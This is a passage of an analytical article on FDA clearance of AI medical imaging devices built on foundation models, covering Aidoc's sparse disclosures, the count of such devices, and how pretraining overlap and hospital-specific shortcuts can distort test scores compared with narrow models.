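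Before 2019, the FDA routinely moved a submission to the Traditional route if the change could alter the device's "fundamental scientific technology". It now looks mainly at whether well-established test methods exist. The law firm WSGR notes that these may include the protocols and acceptance criteria from a company's previous clearance. Aidoc could therefore retest the software much as it had in 2023.

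It is debatable whether the switch to CARE1 would have counted as a new fundamental technology under the old policy, since both versions are neural networks that sort scans into two groups. The current policy makes that question mostly irrelevant. The FDA can still convert a Special 510(k) that it considers unsuitable, but Innolitics's record of K243548 lists it as Special. The FDA therefore reviewed the move to a foundation model through the same route it had used for the larger training set in 2023.

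This is reasonable if testing the finished device reliably catches any harm from the new training. Here the test could show that the software was still good, with a sensitivity very probably above 89%, but not that it was as good as the version it replaced. A 510(k) doesn't strictly require the new version to match the old one on every measure, but a hospital that already owns the old one would want to know whether it does.

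Aidoc announced in late 2024 that its first CARE1 application was under FDA review, so the reviewers probably knew about the model, and none of this means that Aidoc hid it from them. The public record doesn't show what the reviewers were told about CARE1 or what they thought of it.

### A disclosure seven months late

The dissection software that the FDA cleared in May 2025 (K251406) went through a similar change, with similar wording. In the summary released by the FDA, Aidoc describes both versions' algorithms as an "artificial intelligence algorithm with database of images".

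In January 2026 the FDA cleared another Aidoc device, K252970, which flags 11 findings on CT scans of the body and uses the dissection software as its predicate. In the summary published by the FDA (2026), Aidoc is more open than before, describing the new device as "foundation model-based" and saying that both devices have modules fine-tuned from a locked (no longer changing) foundation model. The comparison table also lists the dissection software's algorithm as fine-tuned from a foundation model. For the previous seven months, anyone relying on FDA summaries would have taken the dissection software for a narrow device.

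Aidoc may have changed the wording because it had a different comparison to make. In May 2025 it had to show that the dissection software resembled an older version from before CARE1, so it had little reason to draw attention to the new training. By January 2026 it had to show that a device for 11 findings resembled the dissection software, and a shared foundation model was a similarity worth pointing out. This is a guess about motive, but it fits the way 510(k) clearance works. Companies write these summaries to argue that two devices are alike, so they can be expected to mention whatever helps.

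Even the more open summary gives little detail about training. Its paragraph on how Aidoc developed the algorithm is the same as in the rib-fracture and dissection summaries.

### Counting the devices

Since vendors may not use the term, nobody knows how many cleared devices contain a foundation model. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026) makes an attempt. (SaMD stands for software as a medical device.) Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies with FDA submissions, and it found 14 candidates as of 1 May 2026, which it sorted by strength of evidence:

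| Evidence | Number | Devices |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA summary uses the term "foundation model" | 2 | Aidoc's two triage devices for several findings |
| The FDA summary describes a related technique | 4 | Qure.ai qXR-Detect, Apple's hypertension feature, ArteraAI Prostate, DeepRhythmAI |
| Inferred from press releases, research papers or the range of findings | 8 | Aidoc's rib-fracture software, Tempus ECG-AF, DeepHealth Saige-Dx, Paige Prostate, a2z-Unified-Triage, Annalise Enterprise, Lunit INSIGHT MMG, RapidAI's stroke software |

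Nine of the 14 read radiology images. The others work with heart recordings, tissue slides or the pulse sensor in a watch.

The second and third groups include some doubtful cases. Qure.ai reported replacing part of its network with a vision transformer, a design that many foundation models use. But a company can also train a transformer from scratch for one task, so the design doesn't show what data the network was trained on. Apple used self-supervised learning on data from more than 86,000 people, which is closer to how foundation models are usually trained, though all the data came from one type of sensor.

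The evidence for the inferred group is weaker still. Innolitics includes Paige Prostate because the company later published a foundation model called Virchow, but also says that the cleared product predates Virchow and has a different design, so that device should probably come off the list. It includes a2z-Unified-Triage partly because the software flags seven conditions and its makers call it a "generalist system". A company could train a model with that broad a claim entirely on labelled scans of the seven conditions. The evidence for Saige-Dx, a mammography product, is that DeepHealth announced a partnership with a company that supplies a foundation model.

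The evidence is much stronger for other cases in this group, most of all for Aidoc's rib-fracture software. RapidAI has said that its platform is "underpinned by advanced foundation models", but it is less clear which of its cleared products this covers.

The count may also be too low. Innolitics mentions the dissection software in its text but leaves it out of the 14, even though Aidoc had by then confirmed that the software was fine-tuned from a foundation model. The 14 also exclude a heart device on the FDA's list called "Eko Foundation Analysis Software with Transformers", though a product name is weak evidence. The 14 are best treated as leads, with Aidoc's devices as the firmest cases.

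DeepHealth announced a more recent clearance on 16 September 2026, for Chest XRay, which finds and locates suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes the product as built on a foundation model, and Hall calls it "reportedly one of the first" such chest X-ray products to be cleared. These descriptions come from news coverage of the company's announcement, so the device would fall in the inferred group on Innolitics' scale unless its FDA summary also uses the term "foundation model". They are still far better evidence than the partnership that put Saige-Dx on the list, because they concern the product itself.

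### The FDA's plan to tag foundation models

When the FDA updated its public list of AI devices in July 2025, it announced that it would "explore methods to identify and tag" devices containing foundation models, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*.

There is no sign that the FDA has started tagging devices that use foundation models. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, in a version with decisions up to 29 September 2025, has columns for the date, submission number, device, company, medical specialty and product code, but none for foundation models. The dissection software appears there as "BriefCase-Triage", which doesn't identify the disease. The list had grown to 1,614 devices by the update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consulting firm's guide. The guide's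 October revision still describes tagging as something the FDA intends to start.

Tagging foundation models on the FDA's list of AI devices would be difficult. The FDA identifies devices for the list mainly by searching their public summaries for AI-related terms and by checking their classifications. A similar search for foundation models would find K252970 but miss K243548 and K251406. The agency encourages companies to include the relevant information in their summaries but doesn't require it. In 2025, FDA Law Blog advised readers to be cautious and check other sources when something is missing from the list.

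It is also unclear which devices would get a tag. The FDA refers to a wide range of systems, "from large language models (LLMs) to multimodal architectures", and its stated aim is to help people recognize when a device has LLM-based functions. A base model trained to turn CT scans into lists of numbers might or might not qualify. The agency would also have to decide whether to tag networks that start from ordinary pretrained weights, such as those from ImageNet.

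In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or images, and asked for comments on foundation models (FDA, 2026). Many in the industry had expected draft guidance instead, according to the law firm Covington (2026). The discussion paper contains 26 questions and no policy changes, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Any rules that follow for generative devices may not apply to Aidoc's triage devices, since those only send alerts.

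### Secrecy and the people who need to know

Innolitics suggests that companies write vague summaries to play down technical differences from the predicate and to tell competitors as little as possible. It is speculating about other firms, and it sells help with "how to frame a foundation model architecture for substantial equivalence". But it also says it often sees this strategy in its own work, so it is fairly well placed to judge.

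A company that has spent years collecting and cleaning millions of exams has a good competitive reason not to publish where they came from or how it used them. It could also argue that the public needs to know how well a device works, not how it was made. The FDA seems to partly agree. Its discussion paper proposes a framework in which the evidence a company must provide depends on how independently the software acts and how much harm an error could do, not on whether it contains a language model.

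However, competition can't justify silence about whether a device has a foundation model at all, since Aidoc announced in a press release that its device has one. The argument that results are enough also looks weak after the rib-fracture case. The published results there are too imprecise to show whether the new version is better or worse than the old one, which gives a buyer more reason to ask what changed.

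A hospital that checked the 2023 version on its own patients would want to repeat the check after a change of this size, but the phrase "changes in algorithm training process" gives it little warning. It may also want to know which of its devices share a base model, because those devices could fail on the same unusual scans. Aidoc has said that its CARE models will gradually become the "backbone" of its products, so a hospital that buys several Aidoc products could come to depend heavily on one model.

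Researchers have to sort devices into adapted foundation models and narrow ones before they can compare how often each kind fails. Anyone who had done this from FDA summaries in the autumn of 2025 would have misclassified both the rib-fracture and the dissection software.

Aidoc could have met most of these needs in a few lines by naming the base model and its version, stating whether it had used the test set before, reporting whether anyone had checked the test scans against the pretraining data, and giving the number of scans on which the old and new versions disagreed. These details would be unlikely to help a competitor build its own CARE1. The make-up of the pretraining data is more sensitive, so the case for showing it only to the FDA, in confidence, is much stronger.

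## Pretraining data: overlap with test sets and inherited shortcuts

Pretraining can make a test score misleading in two ways. Some of the test patients may already have been in the pretraining data, which is a form of leakage. The base model may also have learned to recognize hospitals, scanners or groups of patients, and a device built on it may use these as shortcuts. Both problems also occur in narrow models, where they first appeared.

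### How overlap inflates a score

Suppose a triage device finds 82% of aortic dissections in patients it has never seen. On a test with 205 dissections, like Aidoc's, it would find about 168 and fail the company's 80% goal, because the lower end of the confidence interval would be about 76%. Now suppose that 55 of the 205 scans were also in its training data, and that it gets all of those right. If it still finds 82% of the 150 new ones, which is 123, it finds 178 in total. Its apparent sensitivity would be 86.8%, which is enough to pass.

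Overlap inflates the measured accuracy by the overlapping share of the test set multiplied by the difference in accuracy between overlapping and new scans. Here, that is 27% of 18 points, or about five points.

Assuming a perfect score on the overlapping scans is pessimistic if the overlap is only in pretraining, because self-supervised pretraining uses the scans but not the diagnoses. If the device found 50 of the 55 instead, its sensitivity would be 84.4% and it would fail again. Overlap matters more when the pretraining also used diagnoses or radiology reports.

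Researchers have measured the effect in a few real cases. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examines models that answer questions about tissue slides. Most of the public training sets and tests for these models draw on the same archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas. One training set included 92.3% of the patients in one test and all of the patients in another. The team then ran a published model on the first test and compared its accuracy on patients from its training data with its accuracy on new patients. In the largest comparison, the model got 65.9% of 325 items right for patients it had trained on and 62.1% of 58 items right for new patients. By the formula above, overlap would have raised the combined score by about three points.

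That estimate is rough. Zhang and colleagues stress that all four of their comparisons point the same way, with gaps of 3 to 8 points, but the comparisons share some items. The largest gap, 7.5 points, depends on only 14 items from new patients, and one more correct answer would have nearly closed it. The overlap also occurred in a training stage that used questions and answers, so the model had seen more than the images.

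In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) audited three public collections of brain MRI scans that researchers use to train and test narrow tumor classifiers. In the most popular collection, 460 of the 1,600 test images (28.8%) had a near-identical copy in the training set. The team trained nine types of network and scored each with and without those 460 images. The average score changed by less than one percentage point.

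They seem right to conclude that a stable score doesn't show that a test was clean. Among the test images they could trace to a patient, 95.5% came from patients who were also in the training set, so removing exact copies left most of the overlap in place. Removing the copies also couldn't have lowered the score much. If a network gets 96% of the 1,600 images right, including every copied one, it still gets 94.4% of the others right.

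Overlap can be just as hard to spot in a comparison of base models. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of them on pneumothorax, or air around the lung. One, CheXagent, had been pretrained on the test dataset. With its weights frozen, it reached an AUC of 0.954, while two models with no reported exposure reached 0.958 and 0.964, so readers could not have identified the exposed model from its score.

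### Finding the overlap

The surest way to check for overlap is to compare patient identifiers, but for a base model, only the company that holds the pretraining data can do this. As Phuntsho and colleagues point out, separating patients during fine-tuning doesn't establish that the test set is independent of the pretraining data. A vendor could truthfully report that no patient was in both its labelled training set and its test set, even if every test patient was in the pretraining data.

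Public datasets carry the most obvious risk of overlap. The two most widely used for benchmarking medical image models are the chest X-ray collections MIMIC-CXR and NIH ChestX-ray14, according to *Benchmarking CXR Foundation Models With Publicly Available MIMIC-CXR and NIH-CXR14 Datasets* (2025). Developers looking for pretraining data are also likely to find these collections first.

Public copies of datasets often lack patient identifiers. Vangala and colleagues recovered some identifiers by matching images to an earlier release that still included patient identifiers, and found that 3,064 images came from only 233 patients.

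Without identifiers, an auditor can search for near-duplicate images, but this is difficult in medical imaging because scans of different patients look so alike. A common method reduces each image to a short code (a perceptual hash) and looks for similar codes. When Vangala and colleagues tried it on a collection of chest X-rays with no known duplicates, it flagged 93% of the test images as leaked. They got better results by shrinking each image to 64 by 64 pixels, evening out brightness and contrast, and measuring the pixel correlation between each pair. They counted a correlation of 0.98 or more as a duplicate. Raising the threshold to 0.995 only reduced the number of flagged images from 460 to 432, which suggests that most were real copies.

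Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, searched for test images among 1.85 million figures from medical papers. For the SLAKE test, a first search flagged 19.8% of the images and a stricter one flagged 4.2%. They then inspected 20 flagged images by eye. The matches showed the same type of scan from the same angle, but of different patients, with one possible exception. An auditor who reported the flags without looking at the images would be accusing the developers of leakage on very weak evidence.

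Xu and colleagues also tried three methods that need access only to the model. One checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to a published test's questions in their original order than in a shuffled order, since a model trained on the test may have memorized the order. This method gave some credible signals. The other two flagged BLIP-2, an older general-purpose model that could not plausibly have trained on the medical tests, so the team advises against relying on either of them alone. All three methods need a model that assigns probabilities to text, so they wouldn't work on a triage device that only sends alerts.

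The simplest safeguard is to test only on scans taken after the collection of pretraining data ended. None of those scans can be in the pretraining data, although earlier scans of the same patients could be. The vendor only has to disclose the cut-off date. Aidoc's rib-fracture test probably lacks this safeguard, since its scans apparently date from before the February 2023 clearance, well before the company announced CARE1.

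None of these checks addresses hospitals shared between training and test sets. Zhang and colleagues found one pair of sets that had no patients in common, but every test patient came from an institution that was also in the training set. A model can do well on such a test partly because it has learned features specific to those hospitals.

### Probing for the hospital

To test whether a base model can distinguish hospitals, researchers train a much simpler classifier, called a probe, on its output. They pass images from several hospitals through the frozen base model and save the list of numbers, or features, that it produces for each image. They then train the probe to predict the hospital from those features alone and test it on held-out images. The probe is often a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If such a simple model can predict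 the hospital, the information must be easy to extract from the features. All images of one patient should be in the same set, either training or test, because the probe might otherwise learn to identify patients rather than hospitals.

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, used 2,000 small patches of tissue slides, covering five types of cancer and five medical centers. Always guessing one of the two commonest centers would have been right 25% of the time. The table shows four of the ten models they tested:

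| Base model | Accuracy for medical center | Accuracy for cancer type | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 98.7% | 82.9% | 0.84 |
| Phikon-v2 | 99.3% | 83.0% | 0.74 |
| UNI | 95.6% | 71.3% | 0.88 |
| UNI2-h | 96.0% | 75.4% | 0.93 |

For all four, it was easier to predict where a slide came from than which cancer it showed. The last column is the team's own index. For each patch, they find the 50 others with the most similar features, and count how many show the same cancer and how many come from the same center. The index is the first total divided by the second. If a typical patch had 30 neighbors with the same cancer and 40 from the same center, the index would be 0.75. Of the ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2.

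A high probe score doesn't prove that a device uses the hospital's identity to reach its answer. To test this, de Jong and colleagues examined the errors of a classifier that gives each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbors. For each error, they checked which center the misleading neighbors came from. If the center made no difference, about one in five would have come from the same center as the patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbors did. The classifier made these errors largely because slides from the same center resemble each other.

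A larger study followed in June 2026, when a group that included de Jong published PathoROB, a public benchmark for this problem with around 100,000 patches from 34 medical centers. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind much of the work, reports that the features of 20 widely used models could be used to identify the source hospital with 88–98% accuracy, and that every model had some weakness. In one example, a model labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because the patch came from a hospital that the model had associated with healthy tissue.

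Probing whether a model's features identify patients or hospitals is a good test for the risk of shortcuts but a poor one for overlap. Zhang and colleagues suggest using probes to detect leakage as well, on the grounds that a model whose features reveal these identities has probably been contaminated. In their own probe, one model's features identified the right patient 20.3% of the time, 65 times the chance rate. But any good image model produces similar features for two slides from the same tumor, whether or not it was trained on them.

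### From the base model to the device

In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) traced one set of biases from a base model into disease detection. Google had pretrained the base model on everyday photographs and then on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. The researchers compared it with a conventional network, also pretrained on everyday photographs but then fine-tuned on 76,205 X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection.

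The team passed 38,240 other CheXpert images through Google's model and the conventional network, and found the main directions in which each model's features varied. The first three directions mostly separated healthy from diseased patients. After the team corrected for age and disease rates, men and women should ideally have had the same distribution along these directions, as should Asian, Black and White patients. In Google's model, 10 of 12 comparisons between these groups showed a significant difference, compared with four of 12 in the conventional network.

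The team then trained three disease classifiers on the base model's features. They measured performance as the share of diseased cases flagged minus the share of disease-free cases flagged. Performance at detecting fluid around the lungs was 10.7–11.6% worse for Black patients than the average across groups. Performance at recognizing X-rays with no abnormality was 6.8–7.8% worse for women. The conventional network had substantially smaller gaps between groups.

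The comparison is not entirely fair to the foundation model. All the conventional network's weights were trained on CheXpert, which also supplied the test data. The foundation model's weights stayed frozen because Google provided access only through an interface that returned features. Glocker and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference. The study also covers only one model, from several years ago. It still shows how hard an audit can be, because the team couldn't trace the cause of the bias without knowing more about the pretraining data.

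They argue that a frozen base model is more likely to pass on its biases, since the way it turns images into features can't change. Fine-tuning could override the biases, or strengthen them if the labelled data has the same skew. A developer can also try to remove the hospital information directly. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) used heavily altered images to train a small add-on to a base model, and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information afterwards. The PathoROB team tried other corrections that don't require retraining the base model, which substantially reduced the risk of hospital-driven errors but didn't eliminate it.

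### The same problems in narrow models

Researchers found shortcuts in narrow models years before medical foundation models were common. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from several US hospitals, and showed that such networks could also identify an image's hospital system almost perfectly. Since pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than another, identifying the hospital helped predict the diagnosis.

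The COVID-19 pandemic produced many more examples. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeGrave and colleagues showed in 2021 that models for detecting the disease on chest X-rays relied on hospital-specific markers rather than signs in the lungs. Zhang and colleagues also cite a review by Roberts and colleagues, who found none of 415 studies good enough for clinical use, with duplicated patients among the common faults. Another review, *Machine Learning Models for Image-Based Diagnosis and Prognosis of COVID-19*, rated all 44 of its studies at high risk of bias. Earlier chest X-ray classifiers also showed demographic bias, systematically underdiagnosing Black patients, according to *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*.

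Many narrow models also start from ImageNet weights because, as *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* explains, labelled medical images are scarce. The two best detection entries in the rib-fracture competition did this. The dependency is a fairly minor concern for an audit, since ImageNet's everyday photographs are very unlikely to include a test patient's scan or to teach a network what one hospital's scanner looks like. But the network can still learn shortcuts later, and even general image features can reveal which hospital an image came from. According to Zhang and colleagues, Howard and colleagues reported in 2021 that features from ResNet-50, a standard image network, could identify the source of a tissue slide with an AUC above 0.95.

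Reused public scans are a more serious dependency. Vangala and colleagues found that 82.9% of the second brain MRI collection was also in the first, so a team that trains on one and tests on the other has done little external testing. They also trained a simple model only on file properties, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings. It separated tumor from no-tumor images with 95.9% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy for each class), about as well as some of the image networks. The images came from different sources with different proportions of tumors, so file properties were nearly enough to identify the class. The image networks weren't given these properties, but the pixels may well have retained traces of the source.

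Li and colleagues provide the most direct comparison because they trained one model from scratch alongside their eight foundation models. Their pneumothorax data contained a shortcut. Doctors treat pneumothorax with a chest tube, and a tube was visible in 74% of the X-rays with the disease and 11% of those without. A rule that flagged every X-ray with a tube would have had 74% sensitivity and 89% specificity without using the appearance of the lungs. It would have been useless in practice because patients with a tube already have a diagnosis.

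The team measured how many small pneumothoraces each model found with and without a tube in the picture:

| Model | Sensitivity with a tube | Sensitivity without a tube |
|---|---|---|
| MedImageInsight, frozen | 96.7% | 50.0% |
| MedImageInsight, fine-tuned | 96.4% | 72.0% |
| Ark+, frozen | 93.9% | 48.3% |
| Ark+, fine-tuned | 92.2% | 58.6% |
| RAD-DINO, fine-tuned | 94.4% | 37.9% |
| SegFormer, trained from scratch | 91.1% | 46.4% |

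SegFormer was trained from scratch and still missed more than half of the cases without a tube, so it must have learned the shortcut from the labelled data. The foundation models probably did the same. Fine-tuning significantly improved only two of the eight, and the best result, 72.0%, is imprecise, with an interval of 59% to 82%. The dataset contained only 138 small pneumothoraces without a tube. Even so, an adapted foundation model handled these cases best.

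### Whether broader pretraining dilutes shortcuts

One argument for foundation models is that training on scans from hundreds of hospitals should teach them to ignore the differences between hospitals. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* makes this argument for pathology models, whose pretraining slides come from many laboratories and scanners, but adds that their performance still varies from site to site.

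There is decent evidence for the argument. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) compared twelve pathology foundation models with older ResNet networks under eleven realistic changes to the images. The foundation models were consistently more robust. In the PathoROB tests, large models trained on more diverse data were among the most robust, and *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness across the 20 models. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumors, tested seven models in controlled staining and scanning experiments. Three foundation models were encouragingly robust, particularly after the researchers added a few slides with different staining to the training data.

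But dilution has limits. On PathoROB's version of the robustness index, the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and none was fully robust. Making models larger doesn't seem to be enough, since Yajnik and colleagues found that mid-sized models did as well as larger ones or better. A newer version can even be worse, as Phikon-v2 was in de Jong's tests. Average scores also hide failures on individual images. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) measures robustness image by image and finds that even models that usually group images by biology group some mainly by confounders such as staining or scanning batch.

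A large dataset may also be less varied than its size suggests. More than 700,000 of the roughly 800,000 X-rays used to train Google's model came from India, and Glocker and colleagues mention this as a possible cause of the racial differences.

Broad pretraining can't correct a skewed set of labels. Suppose a vendor fine-tunes a base model on 500 scans with rib fractures, all from one hospital, and 500 without, all from another. The hospital predicts the label perfectly, so training doesn't favor the signs of a fracture over the signs of the hospital. A good base model may make fractures easier to detect, but if it resembles the pathology models, it also makes the hospital easy to identify.

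Broad pretraining probably reduces a model's dependence on which hospital an image came from, but doesn't remove it. Most of the evidence comes from pathology, where each laboratory's stains leave a strong visual signature. CT scanners' hardware and settings also leave signatures, but it is unclear whether CT base models like CARE1 pick them up as strongly.

### What vendors could document and outsiders could test

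A vendor could answer most questions about leakage without releasing any scans. It could name the public datasets in the pretraining data, give the number of hospitals and the date of the last scan, and report how many test patients it found in that data by comparing identifiers. If it found any, it could publish the test score with and without them. Zhang and colleagues propose similar disclosures, including overlap by institution as well as by patient. When the records are too poor to establish overlap, Phuntsho and colleagues recommend reporting "provenance uncertainty" instead of assuming contamination. A vendor that licensed its base model may have to ask the supplier to run the comparison.

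Checking for shortcuts requires different evidence. The vendor could probe its base model for information about hospital, scanner and sex, state whether it froze or fine-tuned the weights, and break down the device's errors by the same categories. It could also repeat a simple check by Vangala and colleagues, trying to predict the test labels from file properties alone. If those properties predict the labels, the test can't show whether the device relies on anatomy.

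An auditor who can't see the pretraining data can't prove that the vendor's test scans didn't overlap with them. It is better to run a new test on recent scans from a hospital that never supplied data to the vendor or for its base model. An outsider can also probe a closed model for shortcuts if the company provides the model's features, as Google did. A triage device provides only alerts, but these can still be informative. If a device wrongly flagged 5% of 1,000 disease-free scans from one brand of scanner and 9% of 1,000 from another, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. It might be due to differences between the patients, though, so the auditor would need to compare similar patients.

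The best test of whether a device depends on a particular shortcut uses cases where either the shortcut or the disease is present without the other. The 138 small pneumothoraces without a chest tube were under 3% of the X-rays that Li and colleagues used, but they revealed a weakness that did not show in the overall scores. But the auditor has to suspect the shortcut first, which is easier when there is a small training set to search. With a closed base model, an outsider has to guess which patterns it may have learned and collect cases to test each guess.

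## Experiments that compare the two kinds of model directly

Researchers can't isolate the effect of pretraining from clearance records, because a vendor may change several things at once and may test too few scans to detect a moderate difference, as Aidoc did with its rib-fracture software. They can isolate it better by training a narrow model and adapting a foundation model with the same labelled images, then testing both on the same patients.

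Pooling scores from separate studies is a poor substitute for testing both kinds of model on the same data. *Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Microsatellite Instability From Haematoxylin and Eosin-Stained Histopathology* covers 51 studies of models that predict a genetic feature of bowel tumors from tissue slides. The median AUC was 0.910 in the 19 studies of foundation models and 0.879 in the 32 studies of narrow ones. That gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12), and even a significant gap might only reflect easier test sets in the foundation model studies.

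### Four head-to-head studies

*Are Traditional Deep Learning Model Approaches as Effective* (Yew, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared RETFound, a foundation model pretrained on about 1.6 million retinal images, with three networks pretrained on ImageNet. It tested how well the models detected four eye conditions, as well as diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease, which leave subtle traces in the retina's blood vessels.

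Two linked studies cover prostate cancer. Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models -- A Panacea for Artificial Intelligence in Pathology?*, built a narrow model that grades how aggressive the cancer looks on biopsy slides. They compared it with two pathology foundation models on more than 100,000 biopsies from 11 countries. Ji, Zelic and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology*, then repeated the comparison on 10,366 biopsy samples from Swedish archives.

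The largest study, *nnFoundation* (Harsy, Wald and colleagues, 2026), pretrained two models on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET scans and tested them on 108 tasks. For chest X-rays, Li and colleagues compared eight foundation models with a SegFormer network they trained from scratch.

| | Main task | Labelled training data | Adaptation | Outside tests | Whose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yew and colleagues | Seven conditions on retinal photographs | From 100 images to full datasets | Fine-tuned | Two or three datasets per condition | Two of RETFound's developers are co-authors |
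| Ji and colleagues | Grading prostate biopsies | 61,483 slides from 4,467 patients | Frozen, with a trained classifier | 14 Swedish regions | The team built the narrow model |
| Harsy and colleagues | Outlining organs and lesions on CT and MRI | Varies across 34 datasets | Fine-tuned | Seven pairs of datasets, plus partner institutions | The team built the foundation model and works on the main narrow rival |
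| Li and colleagues | Finding and outlining air around the lung (pneumothorax) | About 3,000 X-rays | Frozen and fine-tuned | None | The team built none of the foundation models |

The last column matters because people tend to tune their own model more carefully. Harsy's team found that its foundation model performed better, and Mulliqi's team found that its narrow model matched or beat the foundation models. Li's team, which had no foundation model to promote, got mixed results.

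### What makes a comparison fair

A foundation model can look good simply because it was compared with a weak narrow model. The standard strong baseline for segmentation (outlining a structure or lesion) is nnU-Net. This program chooses an image resolution and network shape to suit each dataset, then trains a U-Net from scratch. Researchers usually score the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume that two outlines share divided by the sum of their volumes. A perfect match scores 1, or 100 points.

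Harsy and colleagues give a clear example of how much the baseline matters. They trained four versions of a network to outline the pancreas on CT scans whose resolution differs a lot between directions:

| | Fixed network shape | Shape fitted to the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 56.5 | 63.7 (nnU-Net) |
| Pretrained | 61.8 | 67.0 |

Pretraining adds 5.3 points over the same fixed network trained from scratch, but the fixed pretrained model is 1.9 points worse than nnU-Net. A developer could truthfully publish either result.

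This probably explains much of the apparent conflict between results for CT-FM, another CT foundation model. In *Vision Foundation Models for Computed Tomography* (2025), its developers found that it outperformed an identical network trained from scratch on 73.5% of 117 body structures, though it did worse on organs as a group. But when Harsy's team tested CT-FM on 34 segmentation datasets, it scored an average of 1.1 points lower than nnU-Net. The team's own model was the only foundation model in that test to beat nnU-Net, by 1.9 points. *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging* (2025), a review by Muneer, Zhang and colleagues, also reports that nnU-Net outperformed foundation models that users guide with prompts on breast ultrasound and brain MRI.

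Both models should also get the same labels and the same tuning effort. Ji and colleagues used the same slides and the same type of classifier for all three of their models, but they trained every part of the narrow model on prostate slides and left the foundation models' weights frozen. Their comparison therefore mixes the effect of pretraining with the effect of freezing, and a fully fine-tuned foundation model might have done better. The narrow model also had some pretraining, since its image encoder started from ImageNet weights, according to *The impact of tissue detection on diagnostic artificial intelligence algorithms*. The team had announced the comparison in advance in a published protocol, *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, which makes it less likely that they picked the comparison because they liked the result.

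Yew's team fine-tuned every model but gave RETFound 50 passes through the training data and the others 40, with different learning rates. Such differences can be legitimate because networks need different settings, but a fair study would put equal effort into finding the best settings for each model.

Leakage between training and test data is the last thing to rule out. Before pretraining, Harsy's team removed 88,477 scans that matched images in its test datasets. When removal isn't possible, a paper can disclose the overlap. *A 3D foundation model unifying CT interpretation and segmentation* (2026) reports the scores of one competitor, VoxTell, with a warning that it had trained on annotations that overlap with the test set. The paper also includes a new nnU-Net trained for every dataset, a strong narrow baseline that many earlier papers lacked.

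### Accuracy at home, with many labels or few

When labels are plentiful, the two kinds of model usually do about equally well on patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data. Using full datasets, Yew and colleagues got AUCs for eye conditions of 0.938–0.966 with RETFound and 0.914–0.965 with the ImageNet networks. RETFound had no clear advantage for the three general diseases either.

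With only 100 training images, half of them from patients with the disease, RETFound did better on the general diseases:

| AUC with 100 training images | RETFound | ResNet50 | SwinV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.648 | 0.612 | 0.580 |
| High blood pressure | 0.705 | 0.634 | 0.648 |

The advantage is real, but none of these models performs well. An AUC of 0.648 means the model ranks a patient with diabetes below one without it about 35% of the time. For the eye conditions, the comparison depended more on the choice of narrow network. RETFound beat ResNet50, a design from 2015, on glaucoma and on diabetic eye disease when training images were few, but SwinV2, a newer design with ImageNet weights, was about as good as RETFound.

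Mulliqi and colleagues also found that, for prostate biopsies, foundation models helped when labels were scarce, but the narrow model matched and sometimes outperformed them when it had enough labels. After extensive training, the narrow model also made markedly fewer clinically significant grading errors than the foundation models. In segmentation, Harsy and colleagues report that pretraining improved performance by an average of 3 Dice points with ten labelled scans.

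The type of task also matters. On chest X-rays, Li and colleagues found that the best foundation model, Ark+, reached an AUC of 0.964 for detecting pneumothorax, compared with 0.89 for SegFormer. For outlining small pneumothoraces, SegFormer scored 47.8 Dice points and the best fine-tuned foundation model scored 47.6. With frozen weights, none of the foundation models scored above 43.3. One likely reason is that the team attached only a simple linear layer to each of them, while SegFormer was designed for outlining. In Harsy's tests, pretraining improved one network's outlines but made it worse at classifying scans than the same network trained from scratch.

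These results suggest that vendors with many labelled scans gain only a little accuracy on common diseases by switching to a foundation model. The gain should be largest for rare diseases, but these are also the hardest to audit because few test cases exist.

### Accuracy at new hospitals

To check whether broad pretraining helps at unfamiliar hospitals, Harsy and colleagues fine-tuned models on one dataset and tested them on another from different sites, scanners and patients, in seven pairings. The table shows average Dice scores (the starting score for training from scratch follows from the published percentage that it kept):

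| | Same source | New source | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | about 80.5 | 70.4 | about 10 |
| nnFoundation (convolutional version) | 84.4 | 74.9 | 9.5 |
| Merlin | 81.4 | 70.5 | 10.9 |
| CURIA | 71.7 | 62.7 | 9.0 |

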